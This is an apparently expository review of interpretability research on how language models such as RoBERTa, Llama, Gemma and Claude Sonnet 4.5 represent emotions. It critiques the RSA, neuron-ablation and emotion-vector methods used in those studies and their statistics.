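Partial correlation can also account for properties that have nothing to do with emotion knowledge. Researchers build a "nuisance matrix" for each property and check whether the match with valence remains after controlling for it. Two such properties are the accuracy of the prompts and its spread across training runs. Other good candidates are how common each label is, how long its comments are, how often they contain "you", and what share of comments carry both labels of a pair. GoEmotions contains the data needed to calculate the matrices for these other candidates.

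An untrained copy of RoBERTa would provide a different kind of baseline. In the earlier version, Li and colleagues did compare some simpler representations with people's similarity judgements. Tau was 0.27 for RoBERTa's activations, 0.11 for the trained prompt vectors before they entered RoBERTa, and 0.05 for GloVe word vectors. RoBERTa's activations therefore matched people's judgements better than the prompt vectors did. But an untrained network with the same architecture would also transform the prompts, so the gain need not come from what RoBERTa learned from text.

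Even a network with random weights might have many "valence neurons". If the vectors that enter a layer differ strongly between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, nearly any set of weights will separate the two groups to some degree. If valence accounts for 30% of the variation among the 27 vectors, it will also account for about 30% of the total variation across neurons with random weights. Thousands of matches could therefore reflect a property of the whole layer, even if no neuron specialised in valence during training.

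Li and colleagues also chose and evaluated the neurons on the same 27 emotions. To correct for lucky matches, one could choose the top 4,000 neurons using 14 emotions, which form 91 pairs, and calculate tau on the other 13, which form 78. Neurons that matched by luck would have an average tau near zero on the new emotions. Near-synonyms such as anger and annoyance should stay in the same half, because otherwise some test emotions would be almost the same as those used for selection. Repeating this with many splits would show how much of each attribute's match carries over to other emotions.

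### When the inputs change

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. A neuron that separates joy from grief might also respond to dates, to legal language or to French. A match over 27 emotions can't rule this out, because it depends only on the neuron's activations for those emotions. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which describes a way to explain neurons automatically, therefore stresses testing them on varied data. Many researchers have since turned from neurons to sparse autoencoder features, which are meant to separate what one neuron mixes.

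Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a single dataset can be misleading about what a neuron represents. BERT produces a vector of 768 numbers for each sentence, and they looked for the sentences with the highest values for individual entries. For entry 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, so anyone who had seen only those questions could reasonably have called it a song neuron. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences reported events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels described people taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie.

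To find out how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 randomly chosen neurons, compared with 14% of random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of BERT's vector space, where each collection occupies its own region and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences at the far end of any direction therefore resemble one another, but what they have in common depends on the collection.

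The illusion was only partial, since some words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's scale in more than one collection. Of the word-neuron pairs tested, 23% to 30% showed such a trend in any single collection, and 7.4% showed one in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

RSA avoids part of this problem because it uses a neuron's activations for all 27 emotions, so nobody has to guess the neuron's meaning from its top ten sentences. But every prompt came from a single collection of Reddit comments. A "fairness neuron" might separate the same emotions differently after training on novels or news.

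Bolukbasi and colleagues also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are random weighted sums of the 768 entries, so single neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of them. One could run a similar check on Li and colleagues' data by forming random mixtures of the 3,072 neurons in a layer and testing whether they match valence as often as single neurons do. If they do, single neurons are not special units for valence in RoBERTa.

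In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) trained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, to recognise emotions in English, then recorded 768 neurons on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovene sentences. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons were active for the same emotion in all four languages, and about 35% in only one. Yet the neurons' average activations were similar across languages, with correlations from 0.77 between Arabic and Dutch to 0.94 between Dutch and Slovene. Both results can hold because neurons were classified with a fixed cutoff of 0.5, so a neuron at 0.51 in Arabic and 0.49 in the other languages counts as specific to Arabic. The 35% therefore probably overstates how many neurons change their function, but it shows that a list of emotion neurons made with one cutoff in one language transfers poorly to others.

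*Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) proposes selecting only neurons that respond to the same emotion in several languages. Using more than 50 examples from a single language did not help find neurons that transfer. For RoBERTa, this suggests that prompts trained on a different kind of text would be more useful than additional training runs on Reddit comments.

Switching neurons off also tests specificity. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) did this in three models that process speech. Deactivating the neurons selected for one emotion harmed recognition of that emotion and largely spared the others. In an equivalent result for attributes, switching off RoBERTa's fairness neurons would increase its confusion of anger with sadness, which are both unpleasant but differ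 in fairness, more than its confusion of excitement with relief.

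## Does the model need the matched neurons to infer emotions?

A neuron can match an attribute closely without influencing RoBERTa's answers, for example because its output weights are close to zero. Li and colleagues therefore switched off the neurons that best matched each attribute and tested how well RoBERTa could still recognise emotions in Reddit comments. Accuracy fell further than when they switched off the same number of random neurons, so RoBERTa relies on the matched sets for this task. The experiment provides much less evidence that RoBERTa relies on them because they encode valence, fairness or any other attribute.

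### Switching off thousands of neurons

Li and colleagues took the top N neurons from each attribute's ranking, for seven values of N from 1,500 to 6,000. They then set these neurons' values to zero while running the 27 yes/no tasks on the test comments. GELU maps zero to zero, so these neurons added nothing to their layer's output. They repeated this with all 12 trained prompts for each emotion.

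Switching off thousands of neurons could harm a model whatever the neurons do. Li and colleagues therefore also switched off N random neurons, and defined an attribute's contribution as

(accuracy with N random neurons off) − (accuracy with N matched neurons off)

Suppose accuracy on the remorse task falls from 89% to 84% without 4,000 random neurons, and to 78% without the 4,000 neurons that best match valence. The contribution of valence is then the difference between 84% and 78%, or 6 percentage points.

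They report 34,020 runs. Fourteen attributes, 27 tasks, 12 prompts and seven sizes account for only 31,752, but a fifteenth condition would bring the total to exactly 34,020. That condition was probably a single random set of neurons for each task, prompt and size, used as the control for all 14 attributes. If so, a random set that did unusually little harm would have made all 14 attributes look more important.

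The damage was greatest with 4,000 neurons, 11% of the total. Li and colleagues chart the drops in accuracy but don't print the values. The intact model's accuracy limits how large the drops can be. It averages 83.2% over the 27 tasks, so if guessing scores about 50%, accuracy can fall by 33 points on average. The limit is 46 points for gratitude but only 18 for realization.

Twelve of the 14 attributes contributed significantly at one or more of the seven sizes. The exceptions were relevance to oneself and likeness to a disgusted face. Li and colleagues suggest that these two may need to be combined with other kinds of experience to be useful. The lists of neurons matched to these two may also contain mostly chance matches, or other neurons may have taken over the role of the matched ones.

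The significance tests compared matched and random sets of neurons across tasks and prompts, but each attribute had only one list of neurons at each size. The tests therefore don't show whether another list for the same attribute, made from newly trained prompts, would do similar damage.

### The correlation with human weights

Li and colleagues also tested whether the attributes that matter most to people also matter most in RoBERTa. They had already estimated each attribute's weight from people's judgements of how similar the emotions are. For each of the 27 tasks, they correlated these 14 weights with the 14 contributions. With 4,000 neurons switched off, the average correlation was .473. A t-test on the 27 correlations gave t(26) = 16.7, p < 10⁻¹⁵.

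This p-value is far too small, because the 27 correlations are not independent. They all use the same 14 human weights and the same 14 lists of neurons. If an attribute has a high human weight and its list happens to include neurons that RoBERTa needs for any task, switching off that list harms all 27 tasks, which raises all 27 correlations together.

The reported numbers themselves show this dependence. Researchers usually convert correlations to Fisher's z before averaging them, as Li and colleagues did. Independent samples of 14 points would give z values with a standard deviation of about 1/√(14 − 3) = 0.30 from sampling error alone. The reported t implies a standard deviation of only 0.16, so the 27 correlations are much more alike than independent ones would be. (Li and colleagues give a standard deviation of .030, but this number fits the standard error of the average.)

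It is more realistic to treat the 14 attributes as the sample. For a single correlation of .473 over 14 points,

t = .473 × √12 / √(1 − .473²) = 1.86

which corresponds to a two-tailed p-value of about .09, or .04 if only a positive correlation counts. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.80.

Even this may overstate the evidence, because the correlation with 4,000 neurons was the strongest of the seven that Li and colleagues calculated. Some attributes, such as valence and the happy face, also overlap, so they don't count as separate evidence. On the other hand, averaging the contributions over the 27 tasks first would remove some noise and could produce a higher correlation. Shuffling the names of the 14 attributes and recalculating this correlation many times would give a better p-value.

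The two sets of significant attributes also overlap as little as possible. Switching off the neurons matched to arousal and relevance to others harmed RoBERTa's performance, though neither attribute had a reliable weight in people's judgements. Relevance to oneself and the disgusted face did have a reliable weight, but switching off the neurons matched to them did no reliable harm.

If the correlation is real, it may reflect the quality of the lists. If RoBERTa hardly encodes an attribute, the list for that attribute contains mostly chance matches, and switching them off should do little more damage than switching off random neurons. Researchers could check this by correlating the contributions with the average tau of the neurons on each list.

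### Problems with the random control

The random neurons matched the chosen ones only in number, so they could have differed in how active they were, which layers they were in, and how strongly they responded to the trained prompts.

GELU maps strongly negative inputs to almost zero, so setting an input of −4 to zero changes almost nothing, while setting an input of 2 to zero removes a large signal. If the matched neurons are more active than random ones, switching them off will impair the model more, regardless of what they encode.

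Ranking neurons by tau may well favour active ones, even though tau doesn't depend on the size of the activations. If a neuron's activation hardly differs between emotions, noise from the training runs largely determines the order of its distances, so a high tau is less likely.

A few very important neurons could also distort the comparison. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes "keystone neurons", whose removal makes a language model's performance collapse. The study used several controls that Li and colleagues did not, including random neurons from the same layer and the same type of module, and neurons with unusually large weights. Removing random neurons from the same types of module did only limited damage. If RoBERTa has keystone neurons, a random set of 4,000 contains about 11% of them. A list biased toward active neurons could contain many more.

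Li and colleagues chose the matched neurons for how they separate the 27 prompts when there is no comment, so these neurons also respond to the prompts themselves. The ablation used the same prompts. Switching off the neurons may therefore stop RoBERTa from following the prompt's instruction and doing the yes/no task properly, even if what it learned about emotions is intact.

A control with shuffled ratings would address most of these problems. Researchers would shuffle the valence ratings among the emotions, find the 4,000 neurons that best match the shuffled ratings, and switch those off, repeating this for many shuffles. These neurons would be selected in the same way as the real valence neurons and would also separate the prompts, but not by valence. If switching off the real valence neurons did clearly more damage, the arrangement of emotions by valence would matter for inferring emotions.

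### Whether zero is a neutral value

Setting a neuron to zero can do more than remove its information about emotion. Suppose a neuron outputs 2.1 for comments about grief and 1.9 for comments about joy. The later layers were trained with an input of about 2 from this neuron, so setting it to zero gives them an input they never received in training, as well as removing the 0.2 difference between grief and joy. Replacing the neuron's output with its average, 2.0, would remove only the difference.

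The choice between setting activations to zero and setting them to their average does not always matter. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, switched off parts of five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, and reached the same conclusions with both methods. In the emotion study, Li and colleagues used only zeros. With up to 6,000 neurons at zero, RoBERTa may have been in a state that it never reaches when reading text.

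### What attribute-specific damage would look like

Li and Subramani distinguish between necessity and specificity. A set of neurons is necessary for a task if switching it off does more damage than switching off a random set of the same size. It is specific if it also does more damage to its own task than sets chosen for other tasks do. They measure this with a specificity gap:

(drop from the task's own set) − (average drop from the other tasks' sets)

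For sets made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the gap was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method for choosing the set. Most of these sets were necessary, but largely because the tasks all needed the same parts. For sets of single neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points, so single neurons can be specific to a task, at least when the tasks differ as much as addition and science questions.

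This measure needs some adapting because attributes are not tasks, and RoBERTa never has to judge fairness directly. Damage to fairness would show up as more confusion between emotions that differ mainly in fairness, such as anger and fear. Likewise, damage to arousal should increase confusion between excitement and relief, and damage to valence should increase confusion between excitement and fear. The table shows hypothetical increases in confusion, in percentage points.

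| Neurons switched off | Anger and fear | Excitement and relief | Excitement and fear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Arousal | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Valence | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 |

The specificity gap for fairness is 9 − (2 + 1)/2 = 7.5 points. If every entry were 4 instead, the averages would be the same but every gap would be zero. Li and colleagues averaged the accuracy drops over all 27 tasks, so their results would be the same in both cases.

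The existing data could show whether the damage from switching off an attribute's neurons is specific to that attribute. In the anger task, for example, one can count how often RoBERTa answers "yes" to comments about fear before and after switching off the fairness neurons. Doing this for every pair of emotions gives a table of how much the model's confusion between them changes. If the damage is specific to fairness, the changes should be largest for pairs with very different fairness ratings, even after controlling for the other attributes.

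Li and colleagues tested whether the tasks fall into separate groups by how much performance on them drops. They used Hartigan's dip test, which detects distributions with more than one peak. The result was not significant for any of the 98 combinations of attribute and size (lowest p = .127). They conclude that RoBERTa may infer all emotions through one mechanism.

The dip test is weak evidence for this conclusion. A distribution can have a single peak and still be wide, with some emotions losing nothing and others losing 20 points. The test also seems to have had little power here. If its p-values were evenly spread, about 12 of the 98 would be below .127, but none were. If losing the fairness neurons really did impair the inference of all emotions equally, that would be evidence against attribute-specific damage, because some emotions should depend on fairness more than others.

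The lists may also overlap. If the arousal list contains many valence neurons, switching it off may do damage only because of those neurons. Li and Subramani examined a similar problem by splitting pairs of sets into shared and exclusive parts. For heads and blocks, switching off the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Switching off the exclusive parts mostly harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. Splitting the arousal and valence lists in the same way would show how much damage comes from switching off the neurons that are only on the arousal list.

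### Emotion neurons in Llama models

Later studies have switched off neurons in much larger models. They chose the neurons by emotion category or by their effect on an internal direction. None used RSA, so they don't replicate Li and colleagues' experiment, but they do show which results depend on the choice of neurons and controls.

Lee and colleagues studied two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They generated about 294,000 short dialogues, each expressing happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear or surprise. For every feed-forward neuron, they calculated how often it was active for each emotion, then measured how evenly this activity was spread:

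H = −Σ pₑ log pₑ

where pₑ is the share of the neuron's activity that belongs to emotion e. This quantity, entropy, is low if the neuron is active mostly for one emotion. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and switched off those for one emotion at a time.

In the smaller model, switching off the disgust neurons reduced accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. In the larger model, it made almost no difference, but switching off the surprise neurons reduced accuracy on surprise from 93.17% to 73.83%. Switching off the happiness neurons in the smaller model barely changed accuracy on happiness, and switching off the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger. Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons compensate in such cases. They compared the results with the intact model and not with the effect of switching off random neurons, although the neurons for the other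 five emotions serve as a partial control.

Without its disgust neurons, the model mostly mistook disgust for anger, and without its anger neurons, it mostly mistook anger for disgust. It rarely confused positive emotions with negative ones. This suggests that the neurons helped the model distinguish similar emotions, and that information about valence remained elsewhere in the model.

In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also chose the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy in the smaller Llama model, but used a different collection of dialogues. They compared three ways of suppressing neurons. The table shows the change in accuracy for each emotion, in percentage points.

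| Emotion | Set to zero | Set to the layer's average | Adaptive masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +5.46 | +6.79 | −9.25 |
| Sadness | +4.32 | −1.13 | −8.63 |
| Anger | +7.92 | +5.84 | −10.14 |
| Fear | +1.22 | +5.37 | −7.85 |
| Surprise | −2.85 | −3.59 | −11.42 |
| Disgust | +3.47 | +5.62 | −14.26 |

Setting the neurons to zero improved accuracy for five of the six emotions. Accuracy for disgust rose by 3 points, whereas it fell by 59 points in Lee and colleagues' experiment on the same model. For the middle column, each neuron received the average value of the other neurons in its layer instead of the usual choice, its own average. That value may be as abnormal for the neuron as zero.

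Zheng and colleagues conclude that the standard methods are unreliable, and prefer adaptive masking. This method weakens the 10% of neurons whose activity differs most between the target emotion and other text, without switching them off completely. If accuracy does not fall on a separate set of examples, the masking is strengthened and accuracy is tested again.

This makes the drops in the last column hard to interpret. A procedure that keeps increasing the damage until accuracy falls will probably produce a drop with almost any large set of neurons. To show that the emotion neurons matter more than others, Zheng and colleagues would need to apply the same procedure to random neurons and find a smaller drop.

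### When damage is specific to an emotion

The clearest evidence of specific damage comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested three speech models on three collections of emotional speech. They switched off 0.5% of the neurons and compared four ways of selecting them, all based on how often a neuron is active for each emotion. For one of the models, Audio Flamingo 3, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points.

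| How they selected the neurons | Selected emotion | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Most often active for the emotion | −34.62 | −35.30 |
| Lowest entropy | −6.49 | −1.88 |
| Furthest from the neuron's average over all emotions | −15.17 | −1.96 |
| Largest lead over the second-highest emotion | −14.63 | +0.70 |

The random control lowered accuracy by only 0.13 points. All four selections lowered it far more, but the selection in the first row lowered it equally for every emotion. The model probably needs those neurons for any speech, and with only a random control, they would have looked like emotion neurons. Li and colleagues' experiment has this weakness, because its only control was random neurons.

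With the last two methods, accuracy on the selected emotion fell by 12 to 15 points in all three models, while the average change for other emotions was between −2 and +2 points. When Zhao and colleagues amplified the same neurons, accuracy on the selected emotion rose by 2 to 3 points. Entropy, the criterion in both Llama studies, worked poorly and had almost no effect in the other two speech models, which may help explain why the Llama results were so inconsistent.

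Zhao and colleagues also tried random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones and got results similar to those of the ordinary random control. Differences in layer may therefore matter less than differences in activity. But they also found that larger sets did more damage to other emotions. Li and colleagues' sets contained 4% to 16% of RoBERTa's neurons, at least eight times the share in the speech models, so the damage from these sets was probably less specific.

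Using several languages to select neurons can make the damage more specific to emotion. In three of the models that *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* tested, a method that combines evidence across languages did better on a measure of emotion-specific damage than the best selection from a single language. A simpler way of pooling the languages gave mixed results.

### Removing a few neurons from each layer

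*Do LLMs “Feel”?* is about how a model expresses emotion, whereas the other studies are about how models recognise it. Its authors instructed a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters to reply to everyday events in a given emotion, such as anger. In each layer, they calculated the direction in which the model's internal state moved for that emotion. They then estimated each neuron's contribution to the movement:

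contribution = (neuron's activation) × (its output weights · emotion direction)

The dot product is large if the neuron's output points in the emotion's direction. For example, a neuron ranks highly for anger if it is active and pushes the state towards anger.

The researchers switched off the top 2 to 128 neurons in every layer and measured how far the model's state still moved in the emotion's direction, summed over all layers. Switching off just two to four neurons per layer, or 56 to 112 in the whole model, caused most of the reduction in this movement. Switching off over 30 times as many reduced it only slightly further. Switching off random neurons had a negligible effect, averaged over 10 random selections.

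This result partly follows from the method. The neurons ranked highly because they push the state in the emotion's direction, and the score measures how far the state moves in that direction, so removing them must lower the score unless other neurons compensate. The result shows that a few neurons dominate this movement, and it held for events that were not used to select them. But the score measures only the model's internal state, so the ablation does not show whether the model's replies became less angry or whether it became worse at recognising anger.

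A later experiment in the same study did examine the replies. The researchers assembled groups of neurons and attention heads for each emotion and amplified them without instructing the model to express an emotion. The replies had the intended emotional style in 99.65% of cases. The groups for different emotions overlapped little in neurons (0.056 on average) but much more in attention heads (0.454). The experiment shows that amplifying the groups can produce an emotional style, but not that the model needs them to infer emotions.

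### Changing an appraisal

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* comes closest to testing whether a particular attribute matters. It uses 6,800 event descriptions. The writer of each description had reported which of 13 emotions they felt and rated the event on 23 appraisals, including other-agency (the degree to which someone else caused the event). For each appraisal, the paper fits a direction v in the model's hidden state that predicts the rating.

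These directions overlap, because appraisals often occur together. The authors therefore removed the part of each direction that the other appraisals could account for. Suppose the pleasantness direction is (1, 0) and the other-agency direction is (−0.6, 0.8), since events that others cause are often unpleasant in this example. Subtracting the overlap with pleasantness leaves

(−0.6, 0.8) − (−0.6) × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

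Adding this vector to the hidden state raises the predicted other-agency without changing the predicted pleasantness. Nothing similar prevents Li and colleagues' lists of neurons for different attributes from overlapping.

The researchers added these vectors at layer 9 of a 16-layer Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, then recorded which emotion the model output. Raising other-agency produced more anger, and lowering it produced more guilt. Raising pleasantness produced more joy and pride, and lowering it produced more sadness, guilt and anger. These changes agree with appraisal theory and differ between appraisals, and Li and colleagues' results lack this kind of pattern. The effect of raising both appraisals together is less clear, because the paper reports more pride in its text but more joy in a figure caption.

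The effect also depended on the layer. Changes in earlier layers did not produce sensible emotions, and changes in later layers had no effect. The authors suggest that the middle layers overwrite earlier changes, and that the directions for appraisals and emotions have become unrelated by the last layers.

However, the authors acknowledge that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions in the model. In their data, people who reported anger usually rated other-agency high, so the other-agency direction may partly represent anger. The correction removes overlap with other appraisals, but not with emotions. Adding the vector could therefore make the model choose "anger" directly, without affecting any judgement about who caused the event.

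Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the altered model who was responsible for the event as well as which emotion the writer felt. If the vector works through the appraisal, the model should answer that someone else was responsible more often, even for events where anger is an unlikely response. Researchers could test the RSA neurons in a similar way, by switching off the fairness neurons in a model that can judge fairness and checking whether its judgments get worse.

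## Do newer models show the same human structure, and in which units?

Recent language models can rate emotions when prompted, and researchers have also compared the models' internal activations with human ratings. These internal comparisons use directions in a layer's activation space, distances between whole activation patterns, and sparse autoencoder features, all of which are larger units than the single neurons Li and colleagues used. Valence matches human ratings in at least some layers of every model described here, but arousal matches less reliably. Nobody appears to have used RSA to compare single neurons with human attributes in any model newer than RoBERTa.

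### Asking a model for its ratings

In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same rating tasks that people had completed for published collections of words and photographs. A typical prompt asked the model to rate the word "respectful" for happiness from 1 to 5, answering only with a number. Each model did every task 20 times, as if it were 20 participants.

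GPT-4o's average ratings of words correlated with people's at 0.90 for valence, 0.79 for arousal, and between 0.89 and 0.93 for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Across models and collections, arousal had the weakest match (0.59 to 0.81). The models' 20 answers to an item varied less than people's answers did, so the models reproduced people's average ratings better than the disagreement between people.

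These correlations don't show how a model arrives at its ratings. The human word ratings date from 1999 and 2007, so some of them may be in the models' training data. A model might also compute how pleasant an emotion is only when asked, and represent emotions quite differently when processing ordinary text.

*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) compares models with brains, but it has the same limitation because it uses the models' answers rather than their activations. It collected millions of similarity judgements from models, much as Li and colleagues had asked 61 people to compare emotions. The emotion space it built from a multimodal model's judgements predicted activity in people's emotion-processing brain networks better than people's self-reports did.

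### From neurons to directions

Most studies of newer models' internals examine the vector that passes from layer to layer, called the residual stream, instead of the feed-forward neurons. They look for a direction in it, which is a set of weights u, and calculate one number per emotion:

position = u · h = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + …

where h is the average residual stream for that emotion.

A direction can recover an attribute that no single neuron matches, as the earlier example with two imaginary neurons shows. One neuron added arousal to valence, the other subtracted arousal from valence, and each had a tau of 0 with valence. Yet half the sum of their activations equals valence, and half the difference equals arousal.

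Choosing the weights freely can also produce meaningless matches. A residual stream has thousands of entries, so with only 27 emotions, some direction will fit almost any ratings perfectly, and even the number of letters in each emotion's name. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the direction without using the ratings, for example with principal component analysis, which Li and colleagues used to condense the appraisal questions. The first component is the direction along which the emotions differ most. If the emotions' positions on it correlate with human valence ratings, the emotions in that layer differ most in pleasantness.

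This method can miss an attribute that a model encodes along a less prominent direction. The studies that used it also tested only valence and arousal, so they provide no evidence about fairness, control or most of Li and colleagues' other attributes.

The resulting correlations are not comparable with the much lower taus for RoBERTa. If positions and ratings are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.81 between them corresponds to only about 0.66 between the squared distances computed from them. The tau of 0.22 between RoBERTa's whole activation pattern and valence also reflects every other difference between the emotions, most of which a single component leaves out.

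### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about a character who feels a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words (205,200 in total).

They then recorded the model's residual stream as it processed the stories. They averaged it over each story from the 50th token (a word or part of a word) onward, because the emotion should be apparent by then. The emotion vector for grief is

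v(grief) = (average over the grief stories) − (average over all 171 emotions)

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common, such as narrative style. The shared topics also help keep differences in subject matter out of the vectors.

Some unrelated differences remained. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore collected activations on emotionally neutral conversations, found the components that explained half of their variation, and removed these from every emotion vector:

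v − (v · p₁)p₁ − (v · p₂)p₂ − …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the components, each with a length of one.

At a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, the first component of the 171 emotion vectors explained about 27% of their variation and the second about 14%. Across the 45 emotions with human ratings from a 1977 study, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. In some layers, arousal was spread over the second and third components.

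They used RSA to compare layers with each other, not with people. At each of 14 evenly spaced layers, they calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of emotion vectors, then compared the 14 resulting matrices. The arrangement of emotions stayed much the same from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

Sofroniew and colleagues regard this geometry as a sanity check and expect that much simpler representations of the stories might show it too. Other tests provide better evidence that the vectors track meaning. In one, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol, and only the dose varies between versions of the message. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000.

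Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised the activity's score in a ranking based on the model's choices by 212 points on average. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, the size of this effect correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector's normal activation had predicted the model's choices.

### How much of the structure is already in the words

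Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the geometric part of this work on Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, using 205,200 new stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to the same design. This version of Gemma was not trained as an assistant, so any structure in it must come from learning to predict text.

The first component correlated with valence at 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.85), and the second with arousal at 0.67 (0.48 to 0.80). Shuffling the emotion names 5,000 times never produced a correlation as high as either. Both of Claude's values lie inside these intervals, so 45 emotions are too few to show that the two models differ.

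Hollowell also measured how much structure exists before the model does any processing. Each token enters the model as a fixed vector, its embedding. He averaged the embeddings of each story's tokens and built emotion vectors from these averages, so the result depends only on which words the stories contain.

| | Embeddings only | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
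| Second component and arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Similarity to layer 31's matrix | 0.88 | 1 |

Much of the valence match therefore comes from vocabulary. Stories about fear and stories about joy use different words, and the embeddings of those words already encode differences in pleasantness. The arousal match depends much more on computation in the layers.

The last row of the table affects how to interpret the stability across layers. In the first 12 layers, similarity to layer 31 averaged 0.89, almost the same as for the embeddings alone. We would therefore expect a similarity near 0.9 between two layers even if the earlier one had added almost nothing to the embeddings. In Gemma-2-27B, the informative change is the rise from about 0.90 to at least 0.98, starting at layer 22.

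The 171 vectors also overlap heavily. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987. Hollowell searched 47,274 documents for the passages that activated each vector most. For 16 fear-related vectors, the 320 top passages had only 72 distinct peaks, many of them about a racing heart. About half of all the vectors had their highest value on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word, compared with two-thirds for random directions. The surrounding passage was usually emotional, so the vectors work better for finding emotional passages than for identifying which word carries the emotion.

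In another RSA, Hollowell compared the similarities between vectors with the correlations between their activity in these documents. The two matrices correlated at 0.91. Much of this agreement follows from the mathematics, because if activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two vectors' activity would equal their cosine similarity, whatever the text was about. The result shows that the geometry extends beyond the stories, but it is weak evidence that the vectors represent emotions.

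### A stable arrangement with a disappearing valence axis

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, extracted vectors for the same 171 emotions from two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They examined nearly every layer and compared the components with ratings from a large word list. The first component's highest correlation with valence was 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. These are the best of many layers, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues reported a value for one layer.

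The correlation peaked at very different depths in the two models. In Apertus-8B, it stayed near zero for the first half of the layers and rose above 0.5 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, it was 0.83 at layer 16, fell to 0.14 at layer 17, and never exceeded 0.21 in later layers. Someone who examined only the layer two-thirds of the way through Gemma-4-E4B would have found a correlation of 0.10 or less and might have concluded that the model does not encode valence.

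Yet the overall arrangement of the emotions changed little. Van der Ben and colleagues measured it with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Here Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the vectors for emotions i and j in one layer, after subtracting the average vector, and Lᵢⱼ is the same for another layer. This is the formula for squared distance correlation, applied to squared distances. CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the emotions identically apart from rotation and overall size. In Gemma-4-E4B, it was at least 0.73 between any two layers, and it did not drop suddenly where the valence correlation collapsed.

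Both results are possible because the first component is just the direction with the most variation. For example, the emotions in a layer might differ in valence and, independently, in how formal the stories about them are.

| | Variation from valence | Variation from formality | First component's correlation with valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Layer B | 9 | 10 | 0 |

The two layers are almost identical, with a CKA of (10 × 9 + 9 × 10) / (10² + 9²) = 0.994. But formality has replaced valence as the largest difference, so valence is now in the second component and the correlation falls from 1 to 0.

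Van der Ben and colleagues likewise conclude that Gemma-4-E4B preserves the information about valence. That is plausible, but they correlated valence only with the first component, and a CKA of 0.73 does not rule out that the information became weaker. Testing several components together, as Hollowell did for arousal in Gemma-2-27B, would show whether it did. At layer 26 of that model, arousal correlated at 0.41 with the second component alone and at 0.71 with the best combination of the second and third.

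### Dependence on the stories

For each model, Van der Ben and colleagues extracted the vectors once from stories written by Apertus-8B and once from stories written by Gemma-4-E4B. The table lists their highest correlations alongside those from the two larger studies.

| Model examined | Author of the stories | Stories per emotion | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
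| Gemma-2-27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 9 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 9 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 9 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 9 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The match with valence hardly depends on the source of the stories, but the match with arousal more than doubles when Gemma-4-E4B writes them, whichever model reads them. A low arousal correlation can therefore be due to the stories rather than the model reading them. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories may vary more in intensity and bodily signs of excitement, but they did not analyse the texts.

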